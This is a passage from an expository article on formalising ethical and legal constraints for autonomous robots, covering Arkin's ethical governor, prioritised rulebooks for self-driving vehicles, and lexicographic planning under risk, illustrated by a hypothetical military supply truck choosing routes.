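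The governor already takes this cautious approach to identifying targets. Operators set a required level of certainty before the mission, and until the robot reaches it, the robot may maneuver for a better view but may not fire.

Even a small error rate matters over many missions. Suppose the truck's software fails to recognize a protected site once in every 100 encounters. Over 50 trips with one such encounter each, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one failure is

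1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39 percent. A veto that no weight can override may therefore still fail fairly often in practice. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognize an imminent breach.

The rule itself must also be precise. The Naval Postgraduate School requires every constraint to have a yes-or-no answer. The question "Is the vehicle outside the hazardous area?" has one if someone has drawn the area's boundary, but "Is the harm to civilians excessive?" does not. Arkin's table lets the software answer the second question by dividing harm into four categories, but a person still has to decide whether a taxi driver's death counts as low damage.

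Finally, the robot needs an acceptable fallback after a veto. The governor's default is to hold fire and resume the mission. The underwater vehicle can abort and return to base, or refer the decision to its commanders. In an example from Brutzman and colleagues, an enemy submarine escapes into a protected marine area, and the pursuing vehicle could ask whether to follow, as a human captain might.

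The truck has no default action that is safe everywhere. Stopping in a narrow lane may block an ambulance, and stopping behind the houses may draw fire toward the families. The planner should therefore send the truck onto a stretch of road only after finding a permitted place where the truck could stop or turn around. This requirement rules out some routes that would have worked, but it makes a later veto much less dangerous.

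### Objections to the governor

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that fully autonomous weapons are unethical because the laws of war require someone to be responsible for a war crime. A commander could be made to take the blame, but Sparrow considers this unjust to both the commander and the victims.

Arkin and colleagues reply that responsibility can be made explicit before the robot is deployed. Their prototype "responsibility advisor" shows the operator every obligation authorizing lethal force and requires the operator to accept each one by checking a box. Those who write the rules of engagement and translate them into software also take on responsibility. The researchers add that cruise missiles and the Phalanx ship-defense gun already use force with some autonomy, and that most people do not think this autonomy makes them unethical.

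The checkboxes would help an investigator identify who approved a rule. They do less to answer the charge of injustice, because an officer who accepted a sound rule could still be blamed if a sensor mistook a farmer for a soldier. Arkin and colleagues concede that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that when a machine learns, its operator may no longer be able to predict what it will do and so cannot fairly be held responsible. Arkin and colleagues answer by keeping that kind of learning out of the ethical parts of their design. The robot can change its constraints only in ways that people can inspect, and never during a mission. Matthias accepts that people can check and correct a machine's explicit rules. But if the robot uses a learned image classifier to tell soldiers from civilians, the governor's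 decisions become unpredictable again because they depend on the classifier's output.

Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, also criticizes the ethical governor directly, calling the concept misleading and dangerous. Matthias argues that the comparison to Watt's steam engine governor is poor because the ethical governor creates a conflict of interest for the robot's designer and operator, which Watt's did not. A mill owner has good reason to want a working governor, since a runaway engine could wreck the mill. An army, by contrast, may want its robot to fire when the governor blocks it from firing, and the army also controls the software.

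This is the strongest of the objections considered here. The two-key rule would stop one officer from quietly deleting a prohibition, but it offers little protection if both keyholders want the same result. An outside inspector with access to the constraints and the record of refusals would be a better safeguard.

Some legal critics argue that nobody could be held criminally liable for an unlawful killing if the machine made the decision. Brutzman and colleagues avoid much of this problem by keeping their vehicles semi-autonomous. A mission specialist tests and approves the orders, and can reasonably accept legal accountability for errors in them. It would be less reasonable for the specialist to accept accountability if the orders were correct but the vehicle misread its surroundings.

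Arkin and colleagues also hold that a robot should refuse an unlawful order, just as soldiers are bound to obey only lawful ones. This conflicts with the NIST design, which promises that vehicles will always obey direct orders. Arkin and colleagues reject a proposal to let robots set their rules aside in emergencies, though they would allow a human commander to do so.

Critics of military drones also object that the technology lets armies carry out missions they would not otherwise have attempted, which adds civilian deaths. Brutzman and colleagues accept that this criticism is partly justified. A governor doesn't limit the total number of attacks, because it checks them one at a time and each of a hundred attacks could pass.

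### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Two simulated scenarios are too few to show how a weapon would behave in harder cases. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is funding work on a broader test. It issued the call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, in January 2024.

DARPA's ASIMOV program aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. In December, DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales, to develop simulators that can vary a scenario and make it progressively harder. The program does not build weapons or write the software that controls them. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, called the effort "wildly aspirational" and said nobody knew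 whether it was possible.

In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues return to the convoy between the hospital and the taxi. They propose simulating many versions of that attack and observing what a weapon does in each. A system's score would depend on the difficulty of the situation, the capabilities that its design and test records support, and its behavior in the simulations.

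The result is a readiness level, with a separate score for each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI. A 0 means the proposed use is illegal, and a 1 means it meets the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers mark improvements on that minimum. An added letter, such as "A" for actively reducing civilian harm, records an ethical ability beyond what the law requires.

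The zero works like a veto on using the weapon at all, while a commander can use the higher numbers to compare lawful systems. These scores would be more informative than a list of prohibitions, but the paper describes a method still under development and gives no scores for any weapon. A weapon could also score well and still cause a rare disaster. If it hits the hospital in three of 10,000 simulated attacks, a commander should see those three runs as well as the score.

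Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that ASIMOV is a two-phase, 24-month program. On that schedule, work under contracts awarded in late 2024 would finish around the end of 2026.

### When every option is forbidden

Suppose rain floods the gully. The ceasefire closes the road, and vetoes protecting the hospital and the families behind the tree line rule out the other routes, so the planner has none left. If its default is to stay at the depot, the truck breaks none of these rules, but the soldiers go without water.

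A designer could treat staying at the depot as a plan and test it like the others. A rule against leaving soldiers in danger would then forbid that plan too, and the planner would have nothing to choose from.

The governor's prohibitions apply only to lethal action, so it can always hold fire and its list of permitted actions is never empty. But a robot protecting soldiers beside a hospital might hold fire while an enemy kills them. An obligation to defend the soldiers could not change that result, because the governor checks its prohibitions first. Many people would accept the outcome to protect the patients, but the software reaches it without comparing the harm to the soldiers with the harm to the patients.

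Arkin and colleagues discuss a related problem, the "soldier's dilemma", in which every choice leads to a poor outcome. A soldier may have the legal right to shoot an armed child in self-defense but still have good reason to look for another way. Their readiness levels would measure whether a system can help with such choices, but do not specify what it should choose.

In the Naval Postgraduate School's method, Brutzman and colleagues assume that the people who write the orders have already settled any conflict between ethical priorities in the mission plan. If they have not, the vehicle can request instructions from its commanders, provided that the radio works and someone answers in time.

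If the truck gets no answer, it can't use its vetoes to choose between the two options. Spending two minutes on the closed road might be much less wrong than drawing fire toward the families, but the software has recorded both only as forbidden.

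## Ranking rules for cases where every plan breaks one

The truck's software needs a violation measure to choose between the closed road and the track behind the houses. This number measures how badly a plan breaks a rule, with zero meaning full compliance. Someone must then rank the rules. If the rule against harming people ranks above the ceasefire rule, and using the track would get people hurt, the truck takes the road and spends two minutes on closed ground.

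### Strict priority

The simplest ranking puts all the rules in one list, in strict order of priority. The software compares two plans on the top rule and goes on to the next rule only if they tie, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because a dictionary sorts words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Bremner and colleagues' humanoid robots compared plans this way.

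Strict priority keeps the truck out of the hospital as long as another route breaks no higher rule. A large penalty does not guarantee this, because a high enough weight on exposure could still send the truck through. A ranking can also choose a route when every route breaks a rule, whereas a set of vetoes would reject them all.

The drawback is that someone has to rank every pair of rules. An army may be sure that harming people is worse than arriving late but not have decided whether arriving late is worse than being seen, so an engineer who has to complete the list will make up an answer.

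### What a rulebook contains

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a ranking that can leave some rules unranked against each other in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They developed it for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. nuTonomy is owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

A rulebook is a finite set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule is a function r that assigns a number r(x), zero or greater, to every possible outcome x. An outcome includes the movements of the robot and everyone else in the scene. If r(x) < r(y), y breaks the rule more than x. Rules can also cover goals such as a comfortable ride or a short trip.

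Censi and colleagues concentrate on what a robot should do once it has to break a rule. For speeding, they suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. If every legal trip scored 0 and every speeding trip scored 1, a car that had to speed for a moment would have no reason to slow down again. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid hitting someone will still brake as hard as it can. They classify no plan as infeasible, so the robot has to choose the least bad plan even if every outcome is catastrophic.

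Any two rules can be related in one of three ways, shown here with driving examples from *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026). One rule can rank above the other, as avoiding a collision ranks above using turn signals correctly. The two can rank equally, as staying on the drivable surface and respecting lane direction do. Or the rulebook can leave them uncompared, as it does with the safety of property and the safety of animals.

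In ScenicRules, a software package for working with rulebooks, an engineer ranks the rules in a text file. Rules on the same line have equal rank, and a list of pairs shows which rule outranks which. Two rules are uncompared if no pair or chain of pairs connects them.

### Comparing two plans

Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, x breaks some higher rule less. In symbols:

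x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is some r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

The notation r′ > r means that rule r′ outranks rule r. Plan x is strictly better than plan y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. If neither is at least as good as the other, the plans are incomparable. A plan is optimal if no available plan is strictly better.

A plan can make up for breaking a rule only by doing better on a higher-ranked rule, not on one that is equal to it or has not been ranked against it. The test therefore treats equal and unranked rules alike, but an engineer may merge equal rules into one, for instance as a weighted sum.

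Censi and colleagues prove that the comparison is transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. When the rules are ranked in a single line, the comparison is the same as strict priority.

### Four routes, four rules

Suppose the gully has drained, the road is open again and the families behind the trees have moved to safety. The commander still wants the water within 30 minutes. The truck's rulebook ranks harm to people first and protected ground, such as the hospital's, second. It ranks lateness, counted in minutes beyond 30, and exposure below both, but does not compare them with each other. The planner predicts no injuries on any route. All the figures, including the times spent on the hospital grounds, are invented.

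| Route | People harmed | Minutes on protected ground | Minutes late | Exposed minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Tree line | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Gully | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Hospital | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The hospital route loses to all the others. The only rule the road breaks more than the hospital route does is the exposure rule (12 minutes against three), and the road breaks the higher-ranked rule on protected ground less (zero against six). The road is therefore at least as good as the hospital route. The reverse does not hold, because the hospital route breaks the rule on protected ground more, and the two routes tie on harm to people, the only rule ranked above it. The tree line and the gully beat the hospital route for the same reason.

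The gully ranks above the road because it has less exposure and is no worse on any other rule. The rules do not rank the gully against the tree line. The gully route has five more minutes of exposure, the tree line route arrives five minutes late, and neither does better on a higher rule, so both are optimal.

If the commander ranks lateness as worse than exposure, the truck takes the gully, because arriving on time makes up for the extra exposure. If she ranks them the other way round, it takes the tree line.

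How a rule measures violations matters as much as where it ranks. This rulebook can select the gully because its lateness rule ignores the first 30 minutes, whereas no weighted sum of travel time and exposure could. If the engineer had used plain travel time and ranked it above exposure, the rulebook would have selected the road, which takes 20 minutes compared with 29 for the gully.

### A hospital or a crowd of refugees

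Now suppose that mines block the tree line, the gully floods again and refugees fill the road. To get through in time, the truck would have to push into the crowd, and the planner predicts that doing so would injure two people.

| Route | People harmed | Minutes on protected ground | Minutes late | Exposed minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road through the crowd | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Hospital | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

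The truck takes the hospital route and breaks the rule on protected ground for six minutes, because taking the road would break the rule ranked above it.

The result depends on the predictions. If the enemy is likely to fire into the compound and the planner expects three patients to be hurt, the road becomes the better choice, although it still injures two refugees. A military lawyer could object that predicting fewer injuries does not make it lawful to shelter behind a hospital. Someone who accepts that argument should rank the protection of hospitals first, or keep the veto and accept that the truck may not go.

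The table also leaves out waiting at the depot, which a rulebook treats as a plan with its own violations. If the soldiers can hold out for an hour while the refugees pass, waiting harms nobody and breaks only the rules on lateness and perhaps exposure, so it ranks above both routes. If the soldiers would collapse in that hour, their collapse belongs in the first column, and waiting may no longer rank first.

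### What a regulator fixes and a maker adds

Censi and colleagues think that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after a public debate. One of their tests, with a Renault Zoe, supports this view.

The researchers gave the car's planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 meters ahead, one in each lane, and were moving slowly toward the car. The car was traveling at 9.5 meters per second, and the researchers limited its braking to 3.5 meters per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 meters to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner selected a swerve into the opposite lane, where the car would have more distance to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above avoiding those that others caused, the planner kept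 the car in its lane, even though the crash would be faster. A manufacturer afraid of lawsuits has a reason to prefer the second rulebook, as does the driver in the opposite lane, but the car's passengers might prefer the first.

A regulator can rank some rules and let manufacturers rank the others. Konstantin Slutsky, a mathematician who worked on rulebooks from the start, gives an example in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*. A law could put avoiding harm to people and property first and leave open whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping away from the curb. Each manufacturer could then rank those two rules itself, below the rule on avoiding harm.

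Censi and colleagues let a maker change an existing rulebook in three ways: by ranking two rules that were not yet ranked against each other, merging rules of equal rank into one, or adding a new rule below all the others. They prove that none of these changes reverses a strict preference of the original rulebook.

For the supply truck, a regulator might publish only two rules, with harm to people ranked above protected ground. Those two rules already make the hospital route the worst of the four. If the maker adds lateness below them and then exposure at the bottom, the truck goes through the gully, while the opposite order sends it along the tree line. The hospital route stays last in both cases. But if the maker inserted "avoid damage to the truck" above protected ground, the hospital route could come first, because the compound's walls shield the truck from gunfire. That would undo the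 regulator's decision. The third operation prevents this by allowing new rules only at the bottom.

A regulator who fixes only the order of the rules leaves a large loophole, because whoever writes the violation measures can also change the outcome. If the maker counts time on protected ground only after the first six minutes, the hospital route scores zero on the top three rules and has the least exposure of the four, so it wins even though the regulator's order is unchanged. The regulation therefore has to fix the measures for the top rules as well.

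Germany's Road Traffic Act already gives human life the highest priority in unavoidable accidents, but most of the ranking is still undecided. The rulebooks in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, too many to debate one at a time, so ordering a dozen groups is more realistic.

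### Computing a plan from a rulebook

Censi and colleagues described how to specify behavior but left efficient planning aside. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and Emilio Frazzoli addressed that problem in *Formal Specification and Control Synthesis of Autonomous Robots Using Rulebooks*, which IEEE Transactions on Robotics published in February 2026. Control synthesis means automatically computing a robot's plan or controller from a formal description of what it should do.

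The paper shows that rulebooks can express several older kinds of specification. A weighted sum corresponds to rules of equal rank that the engineer has merged. Strict priority is a rulebook whose rules are ranked in a single line. Logical rules, such as "always yield to a pedestrian", can be included once each has a measure of how badly it is violated.

In Iowa State University's announcement, Wongpiromsarn says the team's algorithms efficiently produced plans that respect complex priorities and outperformed standard planning methods in situations where those methods fail. The announcement does not name the standard methods or give running times, so it supports the claim that the approach works but not any estimate of how much better it is.

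Wongpiromsarn (2026) explains in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* that the rules in any rulebook can be ranked in a single order without contradicting a preference in the original. A plan that is optimal under that order is also optimal under the original rulebook. A planner can therefore fill in the missing priorities and process the rules one at a time, keeping only the plans that do best on each.

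For the four routes, with lateness above exposure, the steps are:

1. Harm to people: all four routes score zero, so all remain.
2. Protected ground: the hospital route drops out.
3. Lateness: the tree line drops out.
4. Exposure: the gully beats the road by nine minutes to 12.

This is easy with four routes, but on a large map a planner has to discard bad routes before they are complete. According to Wongpiromsarn, the existing rulebook algorithms depend on the violation of a whole trip being the sum of the violations of its parts. Exposed minutes add up this way, so when two unfinished routes meet at a crossroads, the planner can keep only the one that ranks better so far, as it can with a weighted sum.

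For many sensible measures, including the truck's lateness rule, the total for a trip is not the sum of its parts. Two legs of 20 minutes are each on time, but the whole trip is ten minutes late. An engineer can fix this by having the search track elapsed time along with the truck's position, so that arriving at a crossroads after 15 minutes and after 20 count as different situations. The search then has more situations to examine, as happened when the ARGUS planner had to handle deadlines. One of the speed measures that Censi and colleagues suggest, time above the limit multiplied by the largest excess, has the same problem. If a car speeds for ten seconds at up to 10 km/h over the limit and later for ten seconds at up to 20 over, the parts total 300, but the formula gives 400 for the whole trip.

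When some rules are not ranked against each other, the planner may have to keep several unfinished routes at each crossroads, which adds computation. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) addresses this kind of search with approximate solutions.

### How driving planners break rules

Roboticists were working on plans that minimize rule violations before rulebooks existed. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) proposes an algorithm that looks for a path satisfying the most important parts of a specification when no path satisfies all of it. The specification is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The algorithm needs substantially less computation than a straightforward solution.

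*Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) extends the idea to a car's continuous motion. Its planner, MVRRT*, finds the least unsafe paths that reach the destination, then picks the one that minimizes a cost function. The paper describes trials in simulation and on an autonomous vehicle for on-demand city trips.

MVRRT* ranks safety strictly above cost, but reaching the destination in effect outranks both. This may be harmless for a passenger car if the worst available path only crosses a lane marking. But the supply truck would have to reach the platoon whatever the harm, and could never wait for the refugees. A rulebook can treat failing to arrive as another violation, which the designer has to rank among the rest.

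Two related controllers leave no gaps in the ranking. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) requires any two rules to be either equal or ranked one above the other, because its controller works through the ranks in order. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calls this structure a "Total ORder over eQuivalence classes", or TORQ. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes the lowest class and tries again, continuing upward one class at a time. In the truck's case, every route involves some exposure, so the controller would relax the bottom class, which holds exposure and lateness, and find that three routes satisfy everything above it. This method is simple, but someone has to set every priority before the vehicle leaves.

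*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a second planner only when the normal one cannot find a path that satisfies every requirement. The second planner minimizes violations in order of priority. The paper recommends that a safety operator or an automated verification system approve these maneuvers, because the vehicle is deliberately breaking its specification. A truck choosing its route at the depot could wait for a commander's approval, but a car with a pedestrian in front of it would need the automated check.

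The order of the rules can change the path. In another of nuTonomy's tests, the car had to pass a stationary vehicle that blocked its lane. One rule penalized crossing the lane boundary and another penalized passing too close. The researchers changed only the order of these two rules. The car squeezed past inside its lane when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the line to leave more room when clearance ranked higher.

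### Tiny gains on a high rule

Strict priority can produce absurd choices when two plans differ only slightly on a high rule. The truck will choose a route that keeps it on protected ground for 30 seconds over one that keeps it there for 31, even if the first route takes 90 minutes longer. When violations are measured on a fine scale, exact ties are rare, so the top rule that distinguishes the plans settles nearly every choice and the rules below it rarely matter.

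A tolerance, like the thresholds that Bremner and colleagues used, fixes this by treating all violations up to a set level γ as zero:

e(x) = max(r(x) − γ, 0)

Wongpiromsarn uses such thresholds so that lower rules can influence the choice once a plan is acceptable on the higher ones. Her example is a car traveling at 15 meters per second toward pedestrians on the sidewalk. Braking hard to a stop would avoid any collision even if someone steps into the road, and so would keeping its speed and moving one meter out of its lane. Lane keeping ranks above traffic flow and passenger comfort, so without a tolerance the car stops and holds up the traffic behind it. If the lane rule allows a one-meter deviation, the car moves over instead.

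If the software ignores small differences between two plans instead of fixing a level for each plan, its comparisons can become circular, with plan A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. This can happen, for example, if it treats any difference of less than ten seconds on closed ground as a tie and then compares lateness.

| Plan | Seconds on closed ground | Minutes late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 |
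| B | 8 | 10 |
| C | 16 | 0 |

B beats A because they tie on closed ground and B is less late. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because their 16-second difference on closed ground is too large to ignore. Every plan loses to another, so there is no best plan, and the truck's choice may depend on the order in which the planner listed them. With a fixed tolerance of ten seconds, A, B and C score 0, 0 and 6 for closed ground. C loses to both of the others, and B wins its tie with A because it is less late.

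A tolerance also permits unnecessary breaches. If a truck can spend ten seconds on closed ground without penalty, it will do so to save a minute or avoid a puddle. The law may allow no tolerance at all for protected sites, so the designer should apply one only where a small breach is acceptable.

Equal ranks are the better remedy when people want a trade-off between two rules. An engineer can merge lateness and exposure into a single score and keep it below protected ground:

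merged score = a × minutes late + b × exposed minutes

The gully scores 9b and the tree line 5a + 4b, so the truck takes the gully whenever a late minute carries a larger penalty than an exposed one. No choice of a and b sends the truck through the hospital, because the rule protecting the hospital ranks above the merged rule. Censi and colleagues merged rules this way for a lane change near an intersection. They added a penalty for changing lanes late to a weighted penalty for turning, and different weights produced different paths.

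Some rules are too broad for a single rank. "Harm to people" covers both a bruise and a death, and many people would accept a predicted bruise to keep a military truck out of a hospital. A designer can split the rule, ranking death and serious injury above protected ground and minor injury below it. This requires better predictions from the world model, but it keeps the robot from entering protected ground just to avoid a trivial injury.

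### Several optimal plans

When the rulebook doesn't rank some rules against each other, the planner may find several optimal plans and still has to carry out one. Censi and colleagues accept this deliberately, citing the maxim "good specifications specify little." A regulator who doesn't care whether the truck uses the gully or the tree line has no reason to forbid either. Wongpiromsarn also shows that the choice of any optimal plan can be defended, because a plan that does better on one rule must do worse on some rule that is not lower in priority. If someone asks why the truck didn't use the tree line, the answer can be that it would have arrived five minutes late.

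The danger is that the final choice will depend on an accident of the software, such as which plan comes first in a list. If the order changes each time the planner runs, the truck could turn back and forth like the rescue robot, unless a new plan has to beat the current one by some margin. The commander can also settle the choice before departure by ranking lateness and exposure.

However, a commander who ranks one rule above the other will see only the extremes. Suppose the truck could leave the gully halfway and continue under the trees, arriving two minutes late with six exposed minutes. This route is optimal if the two rules are left uncompared. But the planner picks the gully if lateness ranks higher and the tree line if exposure ranks higher, so it rejects the compromise either way. With equal ranks and equal weights, the compromise scores 8, while the gully and the tree line each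 score 9. A commander who wants to consider such routes should ask the planner for all the optimal plans before she ranks the last two rules.

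## Applying a ranking when outcomes are uncertain

The planner can use the truck's rulebook to compare routes only after predicting how many people each one will harm. So far those predictions have been whole numbers. In practice the world model supplies probabilities, and almost every drive carries some chance of hurting someone.

Suppose two routes remain. The village road takes an hour, and the planner expects 12 injuries per 10,000 trips on it. The hill road takes four hours, with 10 injuries expected per 10,000 trips. The soldiers can wait that long without coming to harm. Harm to people is the top rule and the routes differ on it, so the truck takes the hill road, driving three extra hours each trip to prevent one injury per 5,000 trips. The rules on protected ground, lateness and exposure don't affect the choice.

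Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers what strict priority should require when an action only might break the top rule. If any chance of a breach counts, the rule becomes absurdly demanding, because nearly every action has some chance of causing nearly any harm. If the rule applies only when a breach is certain, it almost never applies. The remaining option is a risk threshold below which other considerations may decide.

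Giving harm an infinite penalty instead makes things worse. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease. Their chances of killing the patient are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. Infinity multiplied by any of these is still infinity, so the drugs tie, although the third is obviously the best. A rulebook at least ranks the drugs by the chances themselves, which puts the third first.

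Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that strict priorities can still give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. According to Smith, Lee-Stronach pioneered the use of "de minimis" risks here, meaning risks so small that a decision-maker may ignore them.

### Risk-aware rulebooks

The thresholds that Wongpiromsarn uses for small violations also apply to risks. Each rule gets a risk measure ρ, which turns the range of possible violations into one number, and a plan's score on the rule is the excess over the threshold γ:

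score(x) = max(ρ(x) − γ, 0)

If ρ is the average and γ is 0.002, the village road and the hill road both score zero for harm. The truck takes the village road because the lower rules break the tie in its favor. A third route with 0.0030 expected injuries would score 0.0010 and rank below both.

Wongpiromsarn proves that these preferences cannot run in a circle, because the scores form an ordinary rulebook.

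She also proves that if any plans score zero on every rule, those plans are exactly the optimal ones. If a designer gives every rule a generous threshold, a dozen routes may therefore tie as optimal, and the ranking won't favor the quickest. Setting the threshold for travel time to zero avoids this.

Her example of the car approaching pedestrians on the sidewalk shows how much depends on the settings. The car can continue at 15 meters per second, slow down gently, brake hard or move over by a meter. The model assumes a 0.001 chance that someone steps into the road whatever the car does, and a further 0.009 chance that someone takes any slowing as an invitation to cross. Compared with continuing at the same speed, gentle braking therefore makes a collision ten times as likely, though slightly less severe. The violation measure is the square of the speed at impact.

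| Maneuver | Chance of collision | Violation if it happens | Average violation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake hard | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Move over one meter | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the second-ranked rule, on lane keeping, has no tolerance. The car brakes hard if the designer uses the average violation with a threshold of zero, and carries on if the designer accepts a collision chance of up to 0.001. If the designer uses the worst case with a threshold of 200, the car slows gently, because gentle braking has a worst case of 175, which is under the threshold, and holds up traffic less than an emergency stop.

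Wongpiromsarn concludes that no maneuver is best under every setting. But some settings are hard to defend. For example, with a threshold of 200 on the worst case, hitting a pedestrian at about 48 kilometers per hour does not count as a violation.

### Average, percentile or worst tenth

The choice of risk measure matters even without a threshold. Suppose the quarry road always exposes the truck for 10 minutes. The river track exposes it for 4 minutes if the bridge is open (probability 0.9) and for 40 minutes if the truck has to queue at a ford.

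| Risk measure | Quarry road | River track | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 7.6 | river track |
| 90th percentile | 10 | 4 | river track |
| 95th percentile | 10 | 40 | quarry road |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 10 | 40 | quarry road |
| Worst case | 10 | 40 | quarry road |

The average for the river track is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 40 = 7.6 minutes. A percentile, or "value at risk", is the level that the violation does not exceed on a given share of trips. The 90th percentile is four minutes because nine trips in ten have at most that much exposure. It would still be four if the queue at the ford lasted all day, so it is a poor guide to rare disasters. The mean of the worst tenth, or "conditional value at risk", accounts for the size of the disaster.

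An average suits harms that add up over many trips, such as fuel use or wear. For a single trip that must not fail, an engineer can use the worst tenth of outcomes instead, but should first check how the violation is measured. If a gunner needs 15 minutes to arrive, 40 minutes of exposure is much more than four times as bad as ten, so the engineer should measure the chance of losing the truck instead of the minutes exposed. An average of that chance may then be enough.

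Averages are also easier to compute. Wongpiromsarn explains that existing rulebook planners work only with averages, and only for violations that add up along the route. Tail measures don't add up in this way. If a trip has two independent legs like the river track, the means of the worst tenth of each leg add up to 80 minutes, but the mean of the worst tenth of whole trips is only 47.6 minutes, because both legs rarely go wrong on the same trip. She expects the risk-aware rulebook to be most useful for ranking candidates when several planners each propose a few.

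### Ranked objectives with slack

A threshold doesn't help when every route exceeds it. If the village road has 0.3012 expected injuries and the hill road 0.3010, both are far above the 0.002 threshold, and the truck again drives three extra hours to reduce expected injuries by only 0.0002. An alternative is slack, a permitted distance from the best available result.

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) applies slack to sequences of decisions. It models these as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each possible next situation has a known probability given the robot's current situation and action. A solution is a policy that specifies an action for every situation the robot might reach.

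The planner first finds the best expected value for the top objective. In each situation it keeps the actions that come close enough to the best one, then chooses among those using the next objective. It keeps action a in situation s if

max Qᵢ(s, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ≤ ηᵢ, where ηᵢ = (1 − λ)δᵢ

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected total value on objective i of taking action a and then following the plan, and δᵢ is the slack for the whole journey. The discount factor λ, which is below 1, makes later values count for less. If each step loses at most η, the total loss is at most η + λη + λ²η + … = η / (1 − λ) = δ. With λ at 0.95 and a slack of ten seconds, each step may lose up to half a second.

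Wray and colleagues tested the method on road maps of parts of ten US cities, with a car that can drive itself only on larger roads. When travel time came first, they allowed ten seconds of slack so that the car could favor those roads. Computing a policy for the New York map took about 16,200 seconds, compared with 14,500 for a weighted sum. A graphics processor cut the 16,200 seconds to 526. For Austin, the method took more than four times as long as the weighted sum. The published results focus on computing time and don't show how much the slack improved the routes.

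The step-by-step limit turned out to be too strict. In the ten-second example, it rejects a turn that costs four seconds, even if the rest of the journey costs nothing extra. Miura, Wray and Zilberstein (2022), in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. They apply the slack to the whole plan instead:

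minimize Vₖ subject to Vᵢ − Vᵢ* ≤ δᵢ for every higher-ranked objective i

where Vᵢ is the plan's expected total cost on objective i, and Vᵢ* is the lowest cost possible within the limits already set by the objectives above it.

In a simulated search for a survivor, where time ranked above fuel, small changes in the step-by-step slack caused abrupt changes in the results, while whole-plan slack allowed a finer balance. Miura and colleagues also wrote a search algorithm that examines only the relevant situations. On the larger rescue maps, it solved between 17 and 28 of every 30 cases within an hour each, while a standard method solved none. On one of their racetracks, where the algorithm had to examine about half of all situations, it often had no advantage.

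The best plan under whole-plan slack may be a randomized one. In an example from Miura and colleagues, one path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the other path costs 1 and 0. With a slack of 0.3, a planner that must always make the same choice has to take the first path, but one that can randomize can take the second path on three trips in ten, which lowers the average cost on the second objective from 1 to 0.7.

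If the first objective is harm to people, this means sending the truck down the more dangerous road on three days in ten. The average harm stays within the slack, but each of those trips exceeds it. A commander could reasonably refuse to explain that to someone hurt on one of them. Miura and colleagues accept that fixed plans can be easier to interpret, but finding the best one is NP-hard.

Another weakness of slack is that adding a plan can change which of the existing plans the robot chooses. With a slack of 0.0006 injuries, the truck may take the village road, which is only 0.0002 worse than the hill road. If a 20-hour detour with 0.0005 expected injuries is also available, the village road is 0.0007 worse than the detour and is ruled out. The truck then takes the hill road, which adds three hours to the trip, even though nobody would use the detour. A fixed threshold avoids this, so a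 designer could use a threshold for ordinary trips and slack only when every route exceeds it.

### Measuring what an ethical constraint costs

Neither method tells the commander how much time a limit on harm is costing. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task separate from the ethical requirement so that a developer can measure this. The planner solves

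maximize V(π) subject to ρ(π)

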